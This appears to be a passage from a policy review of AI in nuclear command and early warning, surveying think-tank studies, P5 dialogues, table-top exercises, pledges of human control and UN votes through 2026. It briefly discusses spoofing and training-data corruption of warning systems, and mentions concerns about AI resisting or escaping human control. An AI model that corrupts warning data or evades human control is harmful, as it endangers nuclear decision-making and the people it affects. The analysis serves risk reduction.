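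Afina spoke briefly about nuclear decisions. She told the committee that speed was AI's main advantage when time is short, "especially in the nuclear realm". The risks she listed included the difficulty of fitting AI into established command systems and the limited technical knowledge of the people who would use it. She also described an unexpected way civilian AI could expose information about nuclear weapons. Staff at military bases had used a flashcard app to memorise details of American nuclear weapons in Europe without realising that their cards were public, and the investigative group Bellingcat found the cards. Afina pointed out that a chatbot connected to the app's database could have answered questions about the weapons.

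In the Chatham House paper *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2018), Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis examined how hackers could interfere with nuclear weapons. According to a summary in the trade magazine Professional Security, they judged attempted attacks to be relatively likely and becoming more so. Their most serious scenario for a launch decision involves spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a system false signals that look genuine. The attacker could influence the decision without controlling a missile, by misleading a warning officer who then acts in good faith. Unal and Lewis expected AI to create more openings for such attacks by adding complexity. They also worried about suppliers, whose computers may hold design information and whose products may arrive with weaknesses already in them.

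In *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2023), Chatham House then examined whether research on human behaviour could improve nuclear decisions. The researchers consulted 35 former officials and experts from 13 countries. A roundtable in May 2022 narrowed the subject. The researchers then held eight conversations, each lasting one to two hours, with people who had held senior positions in their states' nuclear decision-making. Ten people later criticised a draft at a workshop. The group settled on four problems: overconfidence, poor communication between rivals, errors, and the low attention that the public and politicians give to nuclear weapons.

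The study is about human judgement, but it also offers a standard for judging AI. People who propose software for early warning usually compare it, openly or not, with a careful officer who has good information. The former officials remembered colleagues who were certain that deterrence would hold or that they could control escalation, and senior figures who thought they needed no training. An AI system that made mistakes might still do better than such people, but it might equally make their judgement worse by giving an already confident official a number that looks certain.

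Messmer and colleagues also recommend using a receiver operating characteristic curve to help state precisely what better early warning would mean. Every warning system has a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and lowering that threshold catches more real attacks but also causes more false alarms. The curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every threshold, the share of real attacks caught against the share of harmless events mistaken for attacks. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. With invented numbers, a system might catch 99% of attacks and misread 1% of harmless events at one threshold, and catch 90% and misread 0.1% at a higher one. Software improves warning only if it shifts the whole curve, so that the system catches 99% of attacks and misreads 0.1% of harmless events. However, drawing the curve requires records of real attacks, and there are none.

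This shortage of data is central to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025). Messmer argues that AI in early warning could lower the risk of nuclear war by giving leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. But nuclear crises are rare, and each depends on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved, so a model trained on other kinds of crisis is more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. She recalls the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and fears that officers would have neither the time nor the information to challenge a similar error by a neural network.

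Both halves of Messmer's argument concern the same systems, but the lack of data affects some tasks more than others. Satellites have observed many missile tests and space launches, from which a model can learn what a single rocket looks like. There have been too few confrontations between nuclear powers for a model to learn what usually precedes an attack. AI that helps identify a rocket plume therefore has a stronger basis in data than AI that estimates whether a rival intends to attack. Messmer's hope of more time is most plausible for identifying plumes, although the time saved may be only seconds, while her warning applies fully to estimating intent.

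To remedy this, she proposes that all nuclear-armed states discuss the role of AI in their forces and make the same promise about human control that Presidents Biden and Xi made.

### Table-top exercises and scenarios

SIPRI and Chatham House mainly asked experts for their views, while the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area, also ran a table-top exercise in which experts played officials responding to an invented crisis as the organisers revealed it. The institute's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) draws on this exercise, interviews and panel discussions. The study lists uses of AI in nuclear command, surveys what states around the world are doing, reports on the exercise, and discusses technical fixes and measures to build confidence between rivals.

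The researchers concluded that their interviews, panels and exercise had confirmed many risks that specialists already knew about. One is that the advantage of moving first may push a state to adopt AI before testing it. Another is a race to the bottom, in which each state drops safeguards because it expects its rivals to do the same.

They also found what they call a "liar's dividend" for attackers. If an attacker corrupts some of the data used by a warning program and the defenders find out, they may be unable to tell which outputs are false. If they distrust all of them, a true warning may go unheeded while they argue. If they keep trusting the program, a false warning may lead them to escalate. The attacker gains either way, and might gain almost as much from a convincing rumour that the data were corrupt. This goes beyond the spoofing that Unal and Lewis described, because the attack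 can work even if the false signal fools no one.

The institute left open whether governments should try to limit AI itself or only particular uses, whatever the technology. Limiting AI itself would mean using computing power, data centres, data or skilled people as proxies for a country's AI capabilities. In nuclear command, the size of a data centre or the number of engineers does not show whether anyone has connected a model to an early-warning display, but another state would find it hard to check compliance with a rule about that connection.

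On April 10, 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology brought more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and members of civil society groups to Washington for a larger exercise. The question, as set out in the institute's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), was how new kinds of AI in nuclear command around the world would change strategic stability and deterrence over the next five years. Participants worked through a scenario. The institute's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) describes bringing those three groups together as a long-held goal. The goal is reasonable, since AI developers and nuclear officials know too little of each other's work. The five-year horizon helps officials who are planning new equipment, but nobody can compare the participants' expectations with events until about 2030.

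CNA, an American research organisation best known for its work for the US Navy, took a narrower subject in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023). The study considers the possible benefits and problems of AI in the United States, Russia and China, which have the three largest arsenals and together hold most of the world's nuclear weapons. It cannot show how AI would affect India and Pakistan, neighbours whose missiles could reach each other's territory in minutes.

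### What experts can establish, and who is missing

Expert exercises are good at finding possibilities. An official might learn from Horowitz that AI kept out of nuclear command could still affect nuclear decisions through conventional war. One plausible path is enough to establish this, whether 14 people or one thought of it. An exercise can also show that specialists from rival countries fear the same thing, which could give diplomats somewhere to start.

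Estimating how likely each path is requires different evidence. Players in a table-top exercise make their choices once, in a crisis written by the organisers, and often know in advance which dangers the organisers have in mind. If the players "confirm" that AI could cause a race to the bottom, this shows that informed people find the danger believable. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* therefore calls for more experimental wargames, in which researchers run the same crisis repeatedly and change one feature, such as whether the players have an AI adviser. It cites the Institute for Security and Technology's table-top exercise as a useful example, though not specifically an experimental one.

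Experiments of this kind need many players because small ones can easily produce dramatic results by chance. A group of 60 makes only ten teams of six. Suppose five teams have an AI adviser and five do not, and that five of the ten launch nuclear weapons. Even if the adviser made no difference, at least four of those five launches would come from the AI teams about one time in ten. Repeating the experiment would be difficult because researchers could invite few people with experience of nuclear command.

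Secrecy also distorts the maps. People who know how a warning system works usually cannot describe it, and those who can speak freely may be guessing. Unal and Lewis noticed that some information about American systems is public but very little about any other country's, according to Professional Security. A map drawn from open sources will therefore show the most detail for the most open governments, and readers could wrongly conclude that the United States has the most dangerous systems because its systems are the best described. Messmer and colleagues had so few declassified cases that they relied heavily on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they warn against treating it as a guide to later crises. Retired officials can fill some gaps, but what they know is how the systems worked when they served.

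The choice of participants matters just as much. For *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, a Chatham House study of arms control, Messmer (2026) surveyed specialists on four relationships, including those between the United States and China and between India and Pakistan. She contacted more than 30 people, all in Europe and North America, and ten replied. Her method, horizon scanning, depends on drawing in as wide a range of expertise as possible, so that researchers can pick out the most striking ideas and show where people disagree. Ten replies can supply ideas, but they can't show how specialists living in Beijing or Islamabad see the matter, and those who replied may differ from those who did not.

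The institutes also draw on a small group of specialists. Lewis, who co-wrote Chatham House's paper on hacking, sat on SIPRI's governing board when SIPRI published its 2019 volume. John Borrie, who wrote that volume's chapter on Cold War automation, contributed a year later to a Chatham House collection on deterrence that Lewis co-edited. This overlap is not improper, and it is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists. But when several institutes reach similar conclusions, that is partly because their contributors have read each other's work and worked together for years.

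Until recently, the people who build advanced AI were largely absent from these exercises. SIPRI's first volume (2019) had 14 authors, who came from universities, think tanks, a Swedish government agency and the United Nations. None came from an AI company, which may be one reason parts of the volume have aged quickly. Its list of abbreviations has no entry for large language models, while the list in SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) does. The 2019 volume also told policymakers not to worry about AI that learns to resist human control. By December 2026, Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), on Chatham House's website, was urging Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI. An expert group can rank only the dangers its members take seriously at the time, so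 its rankings need regular revision.

Newer exercises have included a wider range of participants. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that has worked against nuclear war since 1957, invited 20 specialists, some of them from industry, to Rome for a day in July 2026. Its record of the meeting, *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), covers early warning, command and the use of AI to verify disarmament, and presents a range of views without claiming a consensus. It is harder to get specialists from rival nuclear powers to speak frankly in front of each other. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) draws on dialogues among P5 experts that the organisers kept confidential to encourage frankness. This gives participants more freedom but leaves outsiders with only a summary to judge.

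## Where do experts from rival nuclear powers agree and differ?

Before its confidential talks, the European Leadership Network commissioned reviews of the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature on AI in nuclear decisions. The reviewers presented their findings at a first workshop. At a second, analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies worked on recommendations. They included experts from all of the P5 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises. The network's Alice Saltini wrote up the project in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, published in November 2023 and publicly launched in Vienna in March 2024.

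The US State Department's arms control bureau paid for the project, but the network commissioned no American review. Saltini instead gathered the American views from public documents. Her account of them is therefore closer to what the United States chooses to publish than the accounts of the other four countries, whose reviewers could also point out what their governments avoid discussing.

### What the five have in common

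Experts in all five countries think AI could help to spot threats, sort intelligence, support decisions and keep communications working. None of the five states appears to accept complete automation of nuclear decisions. Experts in all five countries also fear that operators will trust bad data, that an enemy will corrupt the data, and that a rival will adopt advanced AI first. Agreement about these risks need not produce restraint, because worry about corrupted data gives a government a reason to wait but worry about a rival's lead gives it a reason to hurry.

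Saltini looked for statements about AI's usefulness in five functions: early warning, surveillance, decision support, targeting and secure communication. The second column below shows the number of functions for which she cites an official source.

| State | Functions with an official source | Official position on the human role, as of 2023 | Views among the country's experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | A human stays in the loop for nuclear use | AI could speed up warnings and the sending of orders |
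| France | 5 | Humans always have a role in nuclear decisions | France should not bring AI into nuclear command |
| United Kingdom | 3 | Political control of nuclear weapons stays human | AI could predict enemy actions and suggest responses |
| China | 3 | Humans control weapons, with no specific mention of nuclear ones | AI should assist and humans should decide |
| Russia | 0 | Human judgement matters, but its extent is unclear | AI could process radar data and perhaps help to transmit launch orders |

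The count is a poor measure of how far a government supports nuclear uses of AI. France has official sources for all five functions, but they are about military AI in general. Fayet (2023), in *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, found no official French document that directly addresses AI in nuclear command. One of China's three entries rests on official calls for better early warning, which are not the same as calls for AI.

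The second workshop also included two table-top exercises, in which the players believed an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command or was using AI-enhanced tools. Many players preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and even for data analysis, partly because AI gave them more information than they could use. Leaders tended to trust AI's advice when it matched what they already believed, and younger players trusted it more than older ones did. Saltini gives no figures for these findings, so the age difference in particular is only tentative. The players also wanted a separate early-warning system that did not draw on the same AI data.

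### Different meanings of "human in the loop"

The experts agreed more on whether a human should decide than on what that requires. *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), an account of the Vienna launch event by VCDNP, the disarmament centre that co-hosted it, reports that all four panellists found fully automated nuclear systems inconceivable but heard that each state interprets "human in the loop" differently.

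China's official wording leaves room for different forms of human control. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) quotes a 2021 government paper that calls for human control of weapons and for efforts to "ensure human suspension at any time". Suspension is the power of a person "on the loop", who can stop a system, rather than "in the loop", who must approve its actions. The government paper does not mention nuclear weapons, so it is not evidence of a plan for missiles that launch unless someone stops them. Su and Yuan found a general consensus among Chinese scholars, policy experts and some military officers that humans should have the final say at the strategic level. But they also quote a Chinese analysis that treats more autonomous nuclear launchers as technically achievable. It lists reliability, legal and moral opinion,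 and the military's trust as obstacles, and engineers could reduce at least the reliability problem.

Saltini traces the differences between states partly to their nuclear doctrines. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so she expects it to favour AI for early warning, fast response and accurate retaliation. The other four states do not rule out first use, so she expects them to want AI for early warning and rapid decision support. These predictions are nearly the same, which suggests that doctrine has little effect on what a state wants AI for.

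Doctrine and force structure better explain what each state fears. China worries that AI surveillance might find its mobile missile launchers. Russia regards an attack on its nuclear command system as possible grounds for nuclear use, so it worries about keeping communications working after a strike. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a state may fear false negatives as well as false alarms. A government that expects a stealthy conventional strike on its missiles may adopt AI for fear of missing the attack, and warnings about false alarms do not address that fear.

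Military culture affects what experts can discuss. Fayet reports that most French officials who work on deterrence treat AI as a "non-subject", partly because talking about it would spoil the "purity" of nuclear deterrence. In her summary, people in France either think AI is so dangerous that discussing it could provoke a catastrophe, or think nuclear command is so sensitive that AI will never enter it, and neither view leaves anything to negotiate. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) reports that Russian military authors and international relations scholars write in separate journals and only occasionally overlap. A Russian arms control expert may therefore be unable to tell a foreign colleague how Russian officers think about radar software.

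Saltini's third explanation is the relationship between the armed forces and civilian industry. The United States and China both want to use their large commercial AI sectors for defence, but China deliberately merges civilian and military research, while the United States keeps them more separate. In Russia the state directs military technology, and war and sanctions have driven away talent and investment. These differences probably affect how fast each military gets new models, but Saltini does not show that they change what a human would do during a launch.

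China and the United States differ even on what "NC3" means. Su and colleagues find that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring, planning, decision-making and managing forces. If both countries promised to keep a type of AI out of NC3, the American promise could cover a satellite ground station that the Chinese promise did not. Oleg Shakirov, who presented the Russian findings in Vienna, therefore wanted the P5 to write a glossary of AI terms. The Russian review also proposes "fear-mapping", in which states list their worst fears about AI in nuclear command and work out how to prevent each one.

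Saltini's main proposal was a moratorium on the riskiest uses. She would rate a model by its technical weaknesses, such as opacity and false outputs, and then by its place in nuclear command and its degree of autonomy. A language model used to train staff would count as low impact, but the same model would count as high impact if it suggested courses of action in a crisis. The moratorium would last until such models became entirely interpretable. No large language model has met that standard, so in practice governments would be agreeing to a ban with no end date.

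### The Normandy initiative and the Geneva roundtable

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy ran a longer series of talks among P5 experts, the Normandy P5 Initiative. Between 2022 and 2024 they held four in-person roundtables, online meetings, and consultations with the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, supported the initiative. The talks first covered catastrophic risks in general. After one session on AI in December 2023, the organisers devoted the following year to AI in nuclear command.

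According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), the five governments had been unable to agree even on a general declaration that humans would remain responsible for nuclear use. Experts who met online on June 24, 2024 thought governments avoided the subject because of secrecy and competition, because they considered the technology immature, or because they denied there was any risk. Many also insisted that AI could not be discussed separately from cyber and space security, yet the summary suggests that a joint declaration might be achievable if governments did separate them. Discussing them together is more realistic, since a hacked satellite can mislead a warning program, but it also gives each government more reasons to refuse.

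Political figures, military officials, strategists and AI specialists from the five countries then met in Geneva from December 4 to 6. A few weeks earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the participants discussed how to put this into practice. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) lists three principles: human control, explainability and respect for international humanitarian law.

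**Human control.** People would keep control of all nuclear decisions, including the assessment of output from decision-support software. This also covers the officers who judge a warning before the president hears of it, so it goes further than a promise that a human will give the final order. The roundtable added a condition for probabilistic AI, such as neural networks, which estimates what is likely from patterns in data. If a state uses it to detect threats or support decisions, people must have another source of input to compare it with. For example, if a neural network classified a bright spot on an infrared image as a missile, the duty team would also need a radar track or an assessment by analysts who had not seen the network's answer.

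The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), a briefing written with the Strategic Foresight Group, suggests research into backup algorithms trained on different data. Like the second type of sensor in dual phenomenology, a backup algorithm helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

The principle also leaves open what officers should do when the sources disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two independent sources catches 95% of real attacks and mistakes 1% of harmless events for attacks. If both must agree before officers raise the alarm, they will misread 0.01% of harmless events but miss almost 10% of real attacks. If either source is enough, they will miss 0.25% of real attacks but misread about 2% of harmless events. Both rules are consistent with the Geneva principle, so a government that most fears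 a surprise attack might choose the second, while one that most fears an accidental war might choose the first.

The briefing also calls for an air gap, with no electronic connection at all, between the launch command and the systems for early warning and decision support. A faulty or hacked warning program then couldn't send a launch order by itself, but it could still cause one by misleading the people who carried its findings across the gap. The briefing concedes that these people could misjudge the threat if they had very little time, and that future algorithms might not allow effective human control at all.

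**Explainability.** Operators should understand how an algorithm works and be able to get an explanation of its decisions. Rule-based programs can meet this requirement, but neural networks usually cannot. A state that applied this principle strictly would exclude most of the probabilistic AI that the first principle allows with a second source.

The briefing interprets humanitarian law as a ban on targeting civilians, cultural centres and non-military infrastructure. The ban applies with or without AI, but software could make it harder to follow. The briefing warns that someone could manipulate training data so that a program failed to tell military targets from civilian ones. Lawyers now check American strike options long before a crisis, and if a program produced new options within minutes, they would have little time to check them.

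The participants considered transparency between states desirable but set it aside because states would need a way to verify each other's disclosures. The briefing treats transparency as a goal for the distant future and proposes starting with explainability, which a state can pursue without revealing anything to its rivals.

The organisers' accounts of the meeting conflict on the most important technical question. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) includes the view that because neural networks are unpredictable, militaries should not use them at all, especially in nuclear systems. It calls for other sources of input even when the software is rule-based, and describes transparency about the use of AI as critical. The Geneva Centre warns that participants expressed several conflicting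 views and that its summary is not a consensus document. The roundtable is therefore not evidence that P5 experts want to ban neural networks from nuclear command, or that they would accept them with a second source of input.

### Stockholm and Rome

The Normandy talks left out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. On September 22 and 23, 2025, SIPRI brought diplomats and experts to Stockholm from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including at least two outside the P5. The participants worked through three scenarios to examine whether military AI creates new routes to nuclear escalation or makes existing ones more dangerous. If AI mainly worsens old dangers, governments can extend crisis hotlines and other existing measures, but a new danger may need a new rule. SIPRI planned to use the discussions in a publication proposing specific ways to reduce the risk. In January 2026, *Addressing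 Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) still found that national policies and multilateral forums had not thoroughly explored the new risks that arise when nuclear and non-nuclear forces interact.

The Pugwash consultation in Rome on July 13, 2026 is weaker evidence of what rivals think, because the published summary lists participants' professions but not their nationalities. The consultation produced a more demanding account of human control, in which decision-makers must understand the system, be able to challenge its output, have access to independent assessments, and have the authority and time to reject its advice. Without these, a person who approves a recommendation has only nominal control. The Geneva second-source rule would give decision-makers an independent assessment but not the time to reject the system's advice.

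The group also made practical suggestions that the earlier talks had not emphasised. One was to restrict silent software updates, in which a supplier changes a program without telling its users. After such an update, what officers have learned about when to distrust a warning program could no longer apply. The group also suggested technical interlocks, which physically or electronically block an action until someone meets set conditions, and systems that fail in ways their operators can see. The participants wanted governments to agree soon that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, even if nobody can yet verify compliance.

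### From expert talks to official texts

Unofficial dialogue reveals most about government policy when it shows where experts and officials differ. French officials declined to discuss a subject that Fayet wanted the P5 to take up together. In 2023 Chinese experts said more clearly than their government that humans should make nuclear decisions. Xi affirmed that principle a year later, although this does not prove that the experts influenced him. Their views were a good guide to his position but are a less certain guide to the design of Chinese systems. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, points out that China could keep a human in the decision and still use AI in many parts of nuclear command, from early-warning data to targeting. Yuan (2026), who had earlier reviewed the subject with Su, still calls his assessment of Chinese views preliminary.

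The principle of human control has reached official texts, but the dialogues deserve little credit for that. Britain, France and the United States jointly committed to it in 2022, before the European Leadership Network published its reviews. Saltini (2023), in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, then proposed a pledge by all five. Experts at the June 2024 meeting thought such a pledge was achievable because the five had already made similar statements separately or in smaller groups. In Geneva, the experts started from what Biden and Xi had agreed.

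In January 2022 Fu Cong, then China's senior arms control official, also proposed that the P5 governments discuss outer space, missile defence and AI as well as nuclear issues (The Japan Times, 2022). Three years later, the Future of Life Institute found that the official P5 talks still did not cover AI and nuclear weapons.

The more specific proposals have had less success. No P5 government is known to have adopted the moratorium, the second-source rule for probabilistic AI or the air gap as a result of these talks. Governments had a chance to hear the ideas when the organisers met disarmament ambassadors, and may have used some of them privately. Saltini had hoped the NPT's regular meetings would take up the subject, with national reports on managing AI risks and sessions that included companies and academics. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended without a consensus document, according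 to Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens*.

Campaigners tried a more public approach two months after the conference was due to end. Pugwash helped to organise an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts near Rome from July 14 to 16, directly after its own consultation. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that their "Rome Declaration" called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations. Diplomats would have to define "reckless" before negotiating such a treaty, and the Geneva accounts show that experts have not agreed whether it should cover every neural network or only one that officers use without a second source.

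## What have governments promised about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. The wording matters because a launch has many steps. A promise about "the decision to use" nuclear weapons covers the moment when a leader chooses, while one about "all actions critical to informing and executing" that decision also covers the officers who judge a radar signal beforehand and the crews who turn the keys afterwards.

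### The first promises, 2021 to 2022

The idea entered official policy through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body. In 2021 the commission recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a collection of official statements up to July 2026. It also wanted the United States to discuss with Russia and with China how AI affects crises.

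Chris McGuire, who had worked for the commission, then raised the idea at the White House. He recalled on ChinaTalk that in mid-2021 Pentagon officials found the idea strange and asked why anyone would let AI make such a decision. He thinks it got into the Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because officials had more important things to argue about. The Pentagon published the review in October 2022. In a paragraph on unintended escalation, the administration promised that "in all cases" it would keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

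McGuire says it is "profoundly wrong" to interpret this as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command. He wants AI used throughout the system, especially in early warning, as long as the president makes the decision.

Britain had already made its own promise in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022. The government said that it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The wording openly allows for AI in those systems. It keeps politicians in charge of the weapons but does not mention the information they would rely on.

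Britain, France and the United States committed themselves to "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use in a joint working paper submitted to the 2022 NPT review conference. SIPRI dates the paper to July 29. Pranay Vaddi, the senior arms control official on Biden's National Security Council, remembers Britain and France adopting their versions after the American review. Britain and France published their texts before the United States did, but the American wording may still have come first in private drafts.

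### Seoul and Lima, 2024

On September 9 and 10, 2024, South Korea hosted a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a series of conferences outside the United Nations. Its closing document, the "Blueprint for Action", repeats the three governments' wording almost exactly and calls human control and involvement "especially crucial". China did not endorse it, but the United States, Britain and France did, as did Pakistan, which has never joined the NPT.

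Two months later, China accepted a much shorter sentence when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Vaddi, American officials had worked for a couple of years to get China to say something similar to the American policy. The two governments then put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. Vaddi counts this as a success by the standards of arms control between the two countries, but he "wouldn't call it an agreement". McGuire stresses that China rarely says anything about nuclear policy.

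The sentence has no equivalent of "informing and executing". Neither official said whether China had rejected those words or the Americans had settled for a simpler text from the start. China's refusal to endorse the Seoul document is consistent with an objection to those words, but the document covers military AI in general, and China may have objected to something else in it.

### American law and the Trump administration

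Congress put a version of the principle into law in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The section makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when people carry out the president's orders on nuclear use. This comes close to keeping a human in the loop, but it covers only the carrying out of a decision. It assumes that the president makes the decision, and it doesn't require a human to check the warning that leads to it.

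The Trump administration has kept the Biden administration's policy. On October 31, 2025, it joined Britain and France in restating their "long-standing commitment" in full. In its May 2026 national report to the NPT review conference, it promised to keep a human in the loop in all cases "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use.

The 2026 version leaves out the words "all actions critical to". On a strict reading, the 2022 policy required a human in every critical action, while the 2026 version might require only one person somewhere in the flow of information. But the change could also broaden the promise, which no longer applies only to "critical" actions. The administration had repeated the longer wording with its allies seven months earlier, so it probably did not intend a change of policy.

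### The votes at the United Nations

In July 2025 Mexico began consulting other governments about what became the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined Mexico as the original sponsors, according to the UN library's record of the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico's delegate told the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, that the resolution would have no budgetary implications and create no new mechanism, according to the UN transcript of the *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

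The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). On December 1, 2025, the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

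In its 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how they will carry them out. These states would also voluntarily inform other governments of these measures, as far as national security allowed. The demand covers whole command systems, so it is broader than the sentence Biden and Xi accepted.

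Before the vote, six of the seven states that have promised human control had already done so in some form or had at least described it as important. Three of them, Britain, France and the United States, explained their opposition in a joint *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), saying that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They had some grounds for this complaint, because the resolution's passage on the opportunities of AI deals with disarmament, such as verifying that states have given up weapons, and does not mention better early warning.

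Other governments made much the same complaint without voting against the resolution. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance AI's risks and opportunities, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but wanted more on how AI might help prevent nuclear war. It also thought the draft mixed the dangers of AI with those of digital systems in general and neglected what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. The complaint about balance therefore does not fully explain the three Western votes against. The request to publish and explain national policies may have mattered too, although the three governments did not mention it.

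Egypt voted in favour but had the opposite complaint, regretting that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back". Russia's vote may reflect its dislike of undefined terms. In comments on an earlier UN resolution on military AI, Russia called human control an important constraint but opposed using phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them clearly. The Mexican resolution does not define "human control and oversight" either.

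On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Explaining its vote, the US delegation rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Britain and France did not oppose the broader resolution, so their votes against the nuclear resolution did not come from a general refusal to discuss military AI at the UN.

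### Debates and new promises in 2026

The broader resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare describes them in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) as the first such gathering under UN auspices. When the First Committee discussed military AI again that October, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. The United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

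Resolution 80/23 had also put AI in nuclear command on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026. Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting the initiative in November 2026. La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026) reports that he described its aim more broadly, as ensuring that AI never decides whether to use any weapon of mass destruction.

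India and Russia also made new promises. In February 2026, two months after India abstained on the resolution, its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (2026), Ballawar argues that this statement and the resolution share a basic conviction. Russia said in its national report to the NPT review conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its top military and political leaders. The wording of the Russian report comes from an unofficial machine translation.

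The review conference closed on May 22, 2026, without a consensus document, as had the previous two. Delegates disagreed on several issues, including the conflict in the Middle East and Iran's nuclear programme, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Negotiators had already removed a passage on AI in nuclear command, so the final draft took no position on AI. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the passage in earlier versions. Russia thus opposed a shared text on AI while promising a decisive human role in its own report. Similarly, Britain, France and the United States had restated their own commitment while rejecting the UN resolution.

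At their first review conference, on December 4, 2026, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons agreed on a statement warning that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks from nuclear weapons. They also called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among the treaty's 75 parties, and all nine boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). Days earlier, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto told a campaigners' forum in New York that fast AI could leave leaders less time to calm a crisis, as Karim reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Fausto also acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately.

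### What each nuclear-armed state has said

In June 2025 SIPRI reported that "just over half" of the nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intended to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use. It did not name them, but the documents it relied on cover five of the nine. These documents were the Seoul blueprint, China's account of the Lima meeting and the 2022 working paper, and the five states are the United States, Britain, France, China and Pakistan. India's and Russia's 2026 statements bring the total to seven.

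| State | What it has said | Date | Form | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
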